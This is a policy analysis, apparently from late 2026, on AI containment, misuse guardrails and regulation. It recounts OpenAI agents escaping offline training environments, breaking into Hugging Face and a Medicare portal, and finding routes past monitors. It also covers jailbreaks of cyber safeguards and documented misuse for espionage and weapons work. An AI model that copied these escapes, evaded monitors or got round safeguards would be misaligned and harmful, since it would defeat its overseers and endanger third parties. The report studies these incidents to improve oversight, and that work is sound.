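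Anthropic is also fixing or removing training environments that rewarded models for getting around restrictions on their tools. Isolation makes it harder for a model to get out, but this change may matter more in the long run because it should make models less inclined to try.

On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it trains its frontier models with no internet access. OpenAI's statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training* (2026), indicates that an offline environment already existed on 20 September and that the agent got out of it. The October arrangement is therefore a stronger version of one that had already failed once.

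It is also not an air gap, because OpenAI reduced the number of outside connections after July but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. The company then had teams of its own agents look for ways out. They found weaknesses in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI says it has since fixed software, tightened its network restrictions and told the vendors what it found.

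In the same statement, OpenAI said that its agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This claim is compatible with the other finding only because it is qualified in two ways. The agents did find routes, but according to OpenAI they could not exploit any of them both easily and without the monitors noticing. A route that monitors can see is tolerable if someone closes it within a minute or two, but much less so if closing it takes as long as it did in September.

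Offline training has not obviously slowed OpenAI down. By 19 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, notes that Astra matches Anthropic's latest model on one index that combines many tests. How much of Astra's training took place after 1 October is not public, so this is weak evidence about how much offline training slows development. It does suggest that a leading company can use an offline copy of the web without falling behind, which nobody has yet shown for an air gap.

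OpenAI plans to keep its models offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company did not explain what those safeguards would look like. Without a stated condition, outsiders will not be able to tell whether OpenAI has reconnected its models because they are safer or because a competitor is ahead.

### What a second barrier adds

OpenAI's two independent blocks use defence-in-depth. A simple calculation shows why engineers like this approach, though its numbers are illustrative because the real failure rates are unknown.

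Suppose each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past a barrier, and a developer carries out 30,000 runs. On average, three will get past it. The chance that none do is 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 95%.

If a second barrier is just as good and fails independently of the first, one run in 100 million gets past both, and the chance of any failure in 30,000 runs drops to about 0.03%. But if 1% of each barrier's failures have a cause that defeats both, about one run in a million gets out, and the chance rises to about 3%.

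| Barriers | Runs that get out | Chance of at least one failure in 30,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 10,000 | 95% |
| Two, fully independent | 1 in 100 million | 0.03% |
| Two, with 1% of failures in common | About 1 in 1 million | 3% |
| Two, with 10% of failures in common | About 1 in 100,000 | 26% |

A tiny overlap thus makes the second barrier about a hundred times less effective than it appears. A third barrier with the same weakness would barely help, because whatever defeats the first two would usually defeat the third. A developer with two good barriers gains more by searching for faults they share than by adding another.

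Shared faults are common. Irregular's mistake affected tests for both Anthropic and Meta, two competitors that might have assumed their risks were unrelated. Two barriers may also run on the same software or depend on the same engineer to set them up correctly. OpenAI calls its new blocks independent, but outsiders cannot tell how independent they are.

The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, but the agents in July acted together. If escapes come in groups, the same average number of escapes will produce fewer but larger breaches. A developer that went a year without a breach could therefore be too quick to conclude that its barriers were sound.

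More capable models are also likely to be better at getting past every barrier at once. If a new model gets past each of the two independent barriers once in 1,000 runs instead of once in 10,000, the pair becomes a hundred times weaker, and the chance of a failure in 30,000 runs rises from 0.03% to about 3%. This supports the view that containment will eventually fail. But defenders also use capable models to find faults first, as OpenAI did in its red-teaming, and it has reserved a substantial amount of compute to keep doing so. Which side is improving faster will have to be measured with each new model.

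### What outsiders have checked

Hugging Face itself discovered and disclosed the July breach, so OpenAI is not the only source for it. But the times for 20 September and nearly everything known about the offline environment come from OpenAI's own report.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine part of its monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and they found several flaws in the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its safeguards in production, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could remove sensitive information from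 the broad summary released to the public.

So the review came before the August protections, the September escape and the strengthened offline environment. It is good evidence that OpenAI's monitoring had faults in July, but it provides almost no evidence about the isolation the company relies on now. Mowshowitz wrote in November that OpenAI had new "somewhat embedded" evaluators, who may be able to provide that evidence.

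OpenAI's list of incidents may also be incomplete. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent AI research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to questions about this when he wrote.

In a useful outside check, evaluators would first list every remaining connection and use the strongest available model to try to escape. They should also stage a fake escape without warning the staff on duty, and time how long the staff take to stop the run. This drill would be cheap, and it would test the part of the system that worked worst in both June and September.

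### Products that have to be online

A company can keep a model off the internet during training and most testing, but not once it sells the model to browse for customers. OpenAI's Dots, for example, visit websites and use apps on a person's behalf. The company can limit which sites they visit or make them ask before paying, but a customer who wants something done online still needs an agent that can affect other people's computers.

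A model trained offline may first use the live web when a customer runs it, or in the few tests that still need a connection. Its good behaviour offline is some evidence of how it will behave online, but models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and a stored copy of the web may give them plenty of clues that they are being tested. Developers could reduce the risk that a model behaves worse online by connecting it gradually, starting with a few sites whose owners have agreed to take part and with staff who can cut the connection immediately. After release, customers will still run far more agents than any company could supervise this closely, so the developer has to rely mainly on the model's refusals and on automatic filters and monitors.

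## Do guardrails stop people from misusing models?

Developers also use refusals, filters and monitors to stop people from misusing a model on purpose. These guardrails prevent a lot of misuse and slow down much of the rest, but no developer has shown that its guardrails stop everyone. How well they work depends largely on who runs the model and how much the developer knows about the user.

### How guardrails work

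The most basic method is to train the model to refuse. Developers reward it for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones, which builds the habit into its weights. This depends on the model recognising harmful requests unlike those in its training. According to *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a determined user can keep trying. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 59%.

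Classifiers, the separate filters that screen requests and answers, can catch an answer that the main model should have refused to give. Developers must decide how suspicious a request must look before a classifier blocks it, and a stricter setting usually blocks more legitimate work as well. Screening also can't show what the user will do with an answer.

Companies use automated systems and human investigators to look for patterns of misuse across many conversations and close the accounts responsible. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Monitoring requires the company to keep records of what its users do, and a ban only works if the user cannot return under another name. A company can also act on suspicion before it bans anyone. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company has trained Astra to adjust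 its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high-risk.

Tiered access gives vetted users stronger models or looser filters than the public gets. It depends on the developer being able to check who those users are, and on the users keeping their accounts secure.

### An imperfect barrier

In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which reviews two years of testing, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported weaknesses in every system it tested. But for some kinds of harmful request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to defeat one model's safeguards as to defeat those of a model released six months earlier.

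Protection also varies between companies. In a July 2026 comparison, the research organisation FAR.AI tried to defeat the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. It defeated two for under $300 each and did not defeat the other two (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). People who want to misuse AI can choose the weakest model, so one company's strong safeguards protect the public much less if its competitors do not match them.

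An essay in Fair Observer calls the word "guardrail" "at best a misleading metaphor". A guardrail on a coastal road is solid, and it affects only the cars that hit it. The writer argues that AI models have no such hard edges, because they produce answers by blending vast quantities of numbers, and that any limit on them is therefore soft. In the writer's view, such a limit makes disaster less likely but still possible, and it makes the answers worse.

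This describes trained refusals fairly well. It is less true of a classifier, which can block an answer outright and leaves the main model unchanged. Road guardrails also fail sometimes, and engineers install them because they save lives on average. The metaphor's bigger flaw is that a road guardrail protects drivers who want to stay on the road, while a guardrail on a model often has to stop someone who is trying to get past it. A safe is a closer comparison. Testing laboratories rate some safes by how many minutes they resist a skilled burglar with tools, and a safe can be useful even if the burglar would eventually open it.

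Guardrails can likewise be worth having because they make misuse take more effort, especially if the developer notices attempts quickly. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours to find a way past a model's guardrails. If the method then works for 1,000 harmful requests, the expert has spent 2.4 minutes on each. If the developer detects and blocks it after ten requests, the expert has spent four hours on each. A fraudster who needs thousands of answers would probably give up if each took that long, but a state intelligence service or someone who needs only one answer might not.

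### Misuse that Anthropic found

The most detailed evidence of real misuse comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025. In mid-September of that year, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that was using its Claude models, and it attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that every class of attacker the company investigated had adopted that campaign's way of working, in which AI carries out much of the attack itself. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. A studio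 in China used Claude to impersonate more than 4,700 people on dating apps, and these personas chatted with at least 25,000 users during two weeks in April 2026. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles.

Guardrails limited how much help some users got from models. In May 2026, Anthropic found that a researcher was using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's biology classifiers had confined this work to its weakest models, which the company believes provided mainly clerical help.

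In another case in May, a classifier blocked a request involving a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where it does not offer Claude, and closed the accounts. The operator was back within days and then began sending biology requests to other companies' more permissive models.

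Guardrails are least effective when a request does not reveal its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the Yemeni group's requests but not all of them, partly because no single conversation showed the whole project. The group test-fired a rocket, and when it apparently failed, they returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever had a working weapon.

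Two other researchers met little interference when they used Claude to study and redesign toxins. Anthropic had designed its biology classifier to keep novices from making known weapons that could kill many people, but these researchers were experts working on new compounds that might become painkillers or poisons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

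Monitoring works less well when criminals use somebody else's account. In the spring of 2026, one activist used access stolen from Anthropic's customers to attack European political parties, media and think tanks for a month, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones, and it cannot count the misuse it missed. It also had a reason to appear vigilant, because it was planning to sell shares to the public, as WDBO noted. Still, the report is more credible because it includes embarrassing details, such as the banned operator's return within days.

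Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This is mildly encouraging for Fable, because the public can use it, though it only came out in June. The finding is weaker evidence about Mythos, because very few people have access to it.

### A trial with 153 novices

Case reports rarely show how much difference AI made, because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without it. A randomised trial can measure that difference directly. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and had them work alone in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their tasks represented the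 main steps in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a type of virus not known to cause disease.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, this difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at keeping cells alive. Combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). If 20% of novices could complete a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 28% could with AI, with an interval from 15% to 52%.

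The models ran with their safety classifiers switched off, so the trial did not test guardrails. The participants struggled with the work itself, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

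Developers have also replaced the models since then, and some of the obstacles in the trial were errors that a better model might not make. When participants tried to assemble DNA, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A novice who gets correct answers still needs steady hands and practice, so nobody can tell from this trial how much more a 2026 model would help.

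AI has made a bigger difference on tasks done entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. AISI found that AI raised non-experts' odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus by a factor of 4.7. The first study used models from about the same time as the laboratory trial, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). So large gains on a computer do not guarantee similar gains in a laboratory.

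There is little evidence about newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus using either Reflection's new model, Beam, or the Chinese model Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither offered material help. But the trial had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real effect. It also had one extreme result, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Anthropic writes that its 2025 models were clearly too weak to help a skilled person do dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer say this of today's models. It added stronger safeguards as a precaution.

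### Guardrails on open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights ends account monitoring and tiered access, because anyone can get the whole model and run it privately. People can also strip the filters and refusals from their own copies, so tests of the released model are a poor guide to how altered copies will behave. Before publishing, a developer should assume that someone will remove the refusals, and should test what the model can do without them.

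Distillation can also copy a model's abilities without its guardrails. Anthropic says its safeguards do not carry over to models that other companies train on Claude's answers. Anthropic found in its own research that such training could help a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the answers contained little about those subjects.

### When guardrails block the defenders

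Open-weight models are also useful in defence, as Hugging Face found when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Its security staff wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the intruder had done. They first tried leading models hosted on the developers' own servers, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The log was full of real attack commands, and the guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026) identifies the models the staff tried as Claude Opus and Fable.

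The staff then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords in the log inside the company, which would have been a good reason to use such a model even if nobody had blocked the requests.

The defenders reported that guardrails got in their way. It is less clear how much harm this did, because Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion with other AI tools and does not say how much time it lost.

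David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, concluded that guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" and that American models should do whatever Chinese models do without issue (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails" and that defenders need the same capabilities. His company depends on open models, so he has an interest in this argument.

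Hugging Face is more cautious in its own disclosure, which says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The episode is also poor evidence that guardrails cannot stop criminals, because OpenAI ran its agents without their usual guardrails for the test.

Developers face pressure both to loosen their guardrails and to strengthen them. The Trump administration blocked Anthropic's newest models after reports that someone had got past Fable's cyber guardrails. A month later, Sacks complained that guardrails were too strict. A more accurate classifier would help with many requests, but an attacker and a defender can submit exactly the same text, so the developer has to know something about who they are to treat them differently.

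### Stronger tools for vetted users

Tiered access is meant to solve this problem. Anthropic reserves its Mythos models for selected organisations, and OpenAI withheld Astra's most advanced cyber abilities from the public, as *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) recounts. OpenAI said in September that it would expand access through its Daybreak program and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards. If a provider had approved Hugging Face's security team in advance, the team might have been able to analyse its log without interference.

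Defenders need approval before an attack, because they can't wait for a background check while an intruder is in the network. Large companies can arrange this easily, but a hospital or a small software firm may not know that it needs to, and AI companies may be slow to approve an organisation they have never heard of. Tiered access also doesn't solve the problem of confidentiality, since defenders still have to send their logs to another company. Security teams should therefore also have a model ready on their own machines, as Hugging Face recommends.

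Vetting is harder in biology. Anthropic believes trusted-user programs are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because a classifier cannot reliably tell what an expert intends. But several of the researchers in its cases held genuine positions at research institutions, so checking their credentials would not have shown whether they could be trusted. Scientists may also not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, where most of the thousands of employees believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

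Thieves also have a reason to target whoever has access, so a developer that gives a powerful model to a hundred organisations has to worry about the security of all of them. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. None of these worked, but the criminal stole working access to other models from at least one company.

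Even with these problems, tiered access is better than giving the strongest cyber tools to everyone or to no one, though its advantage is temporary. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Vetted defenders can use those months to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Small teams and volunteers write much of the software that companies rely on, so the developers of restricted models should approve them early and help them make repairs.

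## Can committees and regulators act in time?

Developers mostly decide for themselves who may use their strongest models and how soon. A public body that wants a say in this must learn what a developer is doing, understand how dangerous it is, decide how to respond, and enforce the decision. An advisory committee can do at most the first three, and usually only if the developer cooperates. A voluntary accord can commit companies to more openness, but they face no penalty for breaking it. A regulator with legal powers can do all four, but it may still act too late because a delay in one task holds up the others.

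### The Medicare breach

The first task proved the hardest in Australia. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It read non-public files as well as public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and ministers called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

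In November, the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws this timeline from them, in Australian time:

- 19 June, about 4 to 5 am: the agent breaks into the portal.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after searching billions of past runs.
- 10 September, 2:42 am: OpenAI emails an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, takes security tips from the public.
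- 11 September, 2:12 pm: staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- 15 September: the agency confirms that the portal has a security flaw.

The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He complained about OpenAI's delay, but also said investigators would look at why the government's systems had not detected it, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

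OpenAI emailed Australia about the breach 83 days after it happened. The company took up to 54 days to record the breach, then another 29 days to send the email.

A legal deadline would have shortened only the second part of the delay. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. If a similar limit had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, Australia would have heard 26 days sooner, but still eight weeks after the breach. A law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents and review the records promptly, because a duty to report does not help a company notice what its agents have done.

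The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in at a statistics portal that hurts nobody probably falls outside this definition. Yet regulators most need to hear about minor breaches, because they can learn from them before a serious one happens.

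Australia also lost time, because the email sat unread for about 35 hours. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke has said that attackers now exploit a new flaw about 10 hours after someone finds it, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If he is right, checking an inbox once a day is too slow for this kind of warning. Naming a contact at each developer and agency would cost almost nothing.

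The government ordered a rapid review and on 10 November accepted all 18 of its recommendations. The most relevant is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Accepting it commits the government to very little, because it only calls for considering such reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no reporting duty and set no start date.

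Albanese has promised more than the review requires, including an AI safety regulator that could test models and impose significant penalties. Ministers are also considering a crime of "failure to prevent". This could make a developer liable for a model's harmful actions if the developer had not taken reasonable measures to prevent them, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Companies that report incidents promptly would probably get some protection from penalties. This is sensible because a company that expects punishment has a reason not to look for incidents.

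None of this will affect OpenAI's conduct in June. According to Head Topics, the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. It kept the review's findings private. Publishing them would have been a useful check on the review's frankness, because Services Australia helped conduct it even though its own inbox had caused part of the delay.

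### Promises to the White House

The United States has relied mainly on voluntary promises. In 2023, the Biden administration secured eight commitments from leading AI companies, including testing models before release and protecting their weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures using a detailed guide based on those commitments.

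The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The results show that outsiders could not tell whether 11 companies had kept their promise to protect their weights. Some may have protected them well, since a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would also have scored zero. Wang and colleagues therefore want companies to disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify. OpenAI scored highest, yet its agents attacked Hugging Face the following year, so even a high score gives limited reassurance about safety.

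The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. On 3 December they met administration officials and set dates for some of the work, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports:

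- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into other computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it is complying with the Accord.

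External auditors are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which left outsiders to search company websites for evidence. However, the companies will choose the auditors and may hire them a month before they have standards to audit. The milestones that CNA lists also don't include publishing the audit results. A company that misses a date faces embarrassment at most. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force, which would fix the lack of penalties but not the other problems.

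### Task forces and the new Congress

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

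The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that at its first meeting the task force commissioned the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, but did not discuss new laws or rules. Emil Michael, one of the leaders, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches and other problems.

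The task force's four leaders have told AI companies that they will not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrections. But the task force has to rely on the powers of existing agencies, because a president cannot give it powers that Congress has not created. It might still be useful, since several agencies otherwise have to piece together the same incident separately. However, none of the four leaders is from the Commerce Department, which took the year's strongest action against a developer.

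The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. A memorandum of 13 October gives it six functions: organising the department's AI cases, preventing overlap between them, recommending priorities, dealing with the Super Intelligence Force, coordinating civil lawsuits, and writing guidance on prosecutions and compliance. Prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. National Law Review finds no separate requirement for the task force's approval but expects notification to slow investigations. The task force may make prosecutions more consistent, but prosecutors generally act after someone has broken the law, and a developer can train a dangerous model without doing so.

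The FTC can act more broadly, because it enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices and can compel companies to hand over documents. At the end of September, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Its remedies can be strong. A 2021 settlement made the photo company Everalbum delete models it had trained on users' pictures. The FTC could also treat a false claim of compliance with the Accord as deception, which gives companies a reason to report their compliance accurately. But its investigations often take years, and it has to show that a company broke the law. Showing that a model is too dangerous is not enough.

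Congress could create new powers, and voters have given it a reason to try. Democrats won both chambers in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over who should lead the work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January, did not rule out a select panel on AI when asked in October. Semafor has since reported that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their areas of responsibility.

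In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee with the House, but on 1 December he lost the Democratic leadership vote to Chuck Schumer, whose closed AI forums had led to little legislation. Schumer has not said whether he wants such a committee.

An AI panel would help if it brought together evidence that several committees now collect separately, but it might not be able to write laws. The House's select committee on competition with China, created in 2023, can hold hearings and make recommendations but must leave legislation to the permanent committees. An AI panel on the same terms would help members of Congress understand the issue, but decisions on legislation would remain with the committee chairs who opposed creating the panel.

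House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to quickly assess the causes of serious AI incidents and advise Congress, using members' contacts in industry and government. But a caucus is an informal group with no power to demand evidence, so companies can refuse to give it information.

### What existing law can stop

The European Union's AI Act gives officials the broadest powers over frontier models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk. It must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, and require a developer to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability or withdraw it from the European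 market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

On paper, these powers cover all four tasks. They were only four months old in December 2026, too new to judge how quickly the Commission will use them. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An order to withdraw a model from Europe would not stop an American developer from selling it at home or using it internally.

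American states have concentrated on the first task. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. They must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, which may not deter a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

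New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter reporting deadline. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, but they do not start until 2028. The original version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have had the state license private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some lawsuits as a reward for good conduct, but no one would have had the power under the bill to forbid misconduct.

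| Law or body | Can it stop a training run? | Can it stop a release? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | No | Commits companies to controls, audits and board reviews |
| Super Intelligence Force | No | No | Coordinates agencies and collects warnings |
| Justice Department task force | No | No | Coordinates prosecutions and lawsuits |
| FTC | Not directly | Not directly | Compels disclosure and acts against unfair or deceptive conduct |
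| US export controls | Not directly | In practice, yes, but on a disputed legal basis | Require a licence to give foreigners access to a technology |
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, in the European market | Requires risk assessments, tests models and imposes fines |
| SB 53 (California) | No | No | Requires published frameworks and incident reports |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | No | No | Requires frameworks and reports within 72 hours |
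| SB 315 (Illinois) | No | No | Requires audits from 2028 |
| SB 813 (Californian bill, as introduced) | No | No | Would have rewarded voluntary certification |

None of these gives an official a clear power to stop a training run. Amodei's proposed law and the Sanders and Casar bill would, but neither is in force. This is a large gap, because OpenAI had not released the agents that broke into Hugging Face and Medicare.

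### The order against Claude Fable 5

The US Commerce Department took the fastest official action of the year. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and had written code showing how to exploit one.

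On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the order came from the department, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The order was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

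The two sides disagree about whether the order was necessary. David Sacks said that Anthropic had refused the administration's earlier request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the weakness could help someone make a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said the tester had exposed only a few minor flaws that the government already knew about. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports both accounts and adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

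Anthropic later tested whether eight other models, some much weaker than Fable, could produce the exploit demonstration, and says that all of them could. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so the government and other researchers could repeat the test. If the result is right, the order did little to keep a dangerous ability from anyone.

The legal basis was also doubtful. The department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it needs a licence to export something, with immediate effect. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreign nationals from every country. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls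 on emerging technology essential to national security.

The main legal question is whether a company exports a model when it lets a foreign national use it. Under the rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable sends questions and gets answers without ever seeing the weights. The department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

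The essay argues that the government could not convincingly reply that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, because the rules treat ordinary software differently. Showing a foreign national in the United States the machine-readable version of a program does not count as an export, although a skilled person can partly reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, thought the government had a plausible legal framework but would find it hard to justify a ban on all remote access. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted the existing rules covered it.

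A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the dispute with Anthropic ended through negotiation. On 26 June, the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable was still restricted. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic also trained a classifier that it says blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases, while blocking more harmless programming requests than before.

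The order fixed one weakness, and it gave the government earlier access to Anthropic's models and more information about how people misuse them. The second result is more valuable because it applies to future models. However, the government might have obtained both results without suspending the models. Ten days before the order, Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system in which developers could give officials up to 30 days with a frontier model before trusted partners received it. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticises the administration for turning so soon to "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had".

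The suspension also did harm. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argues that it hurt the people who defend computer networks and angered European governments. Lawfare describes a lasting loss of trust among users abroad, and developers in other countries promptly advertised models that Washington could not switch off. If customers move to models with weaker safeguards, the suspension may have made misuse slightly easier.

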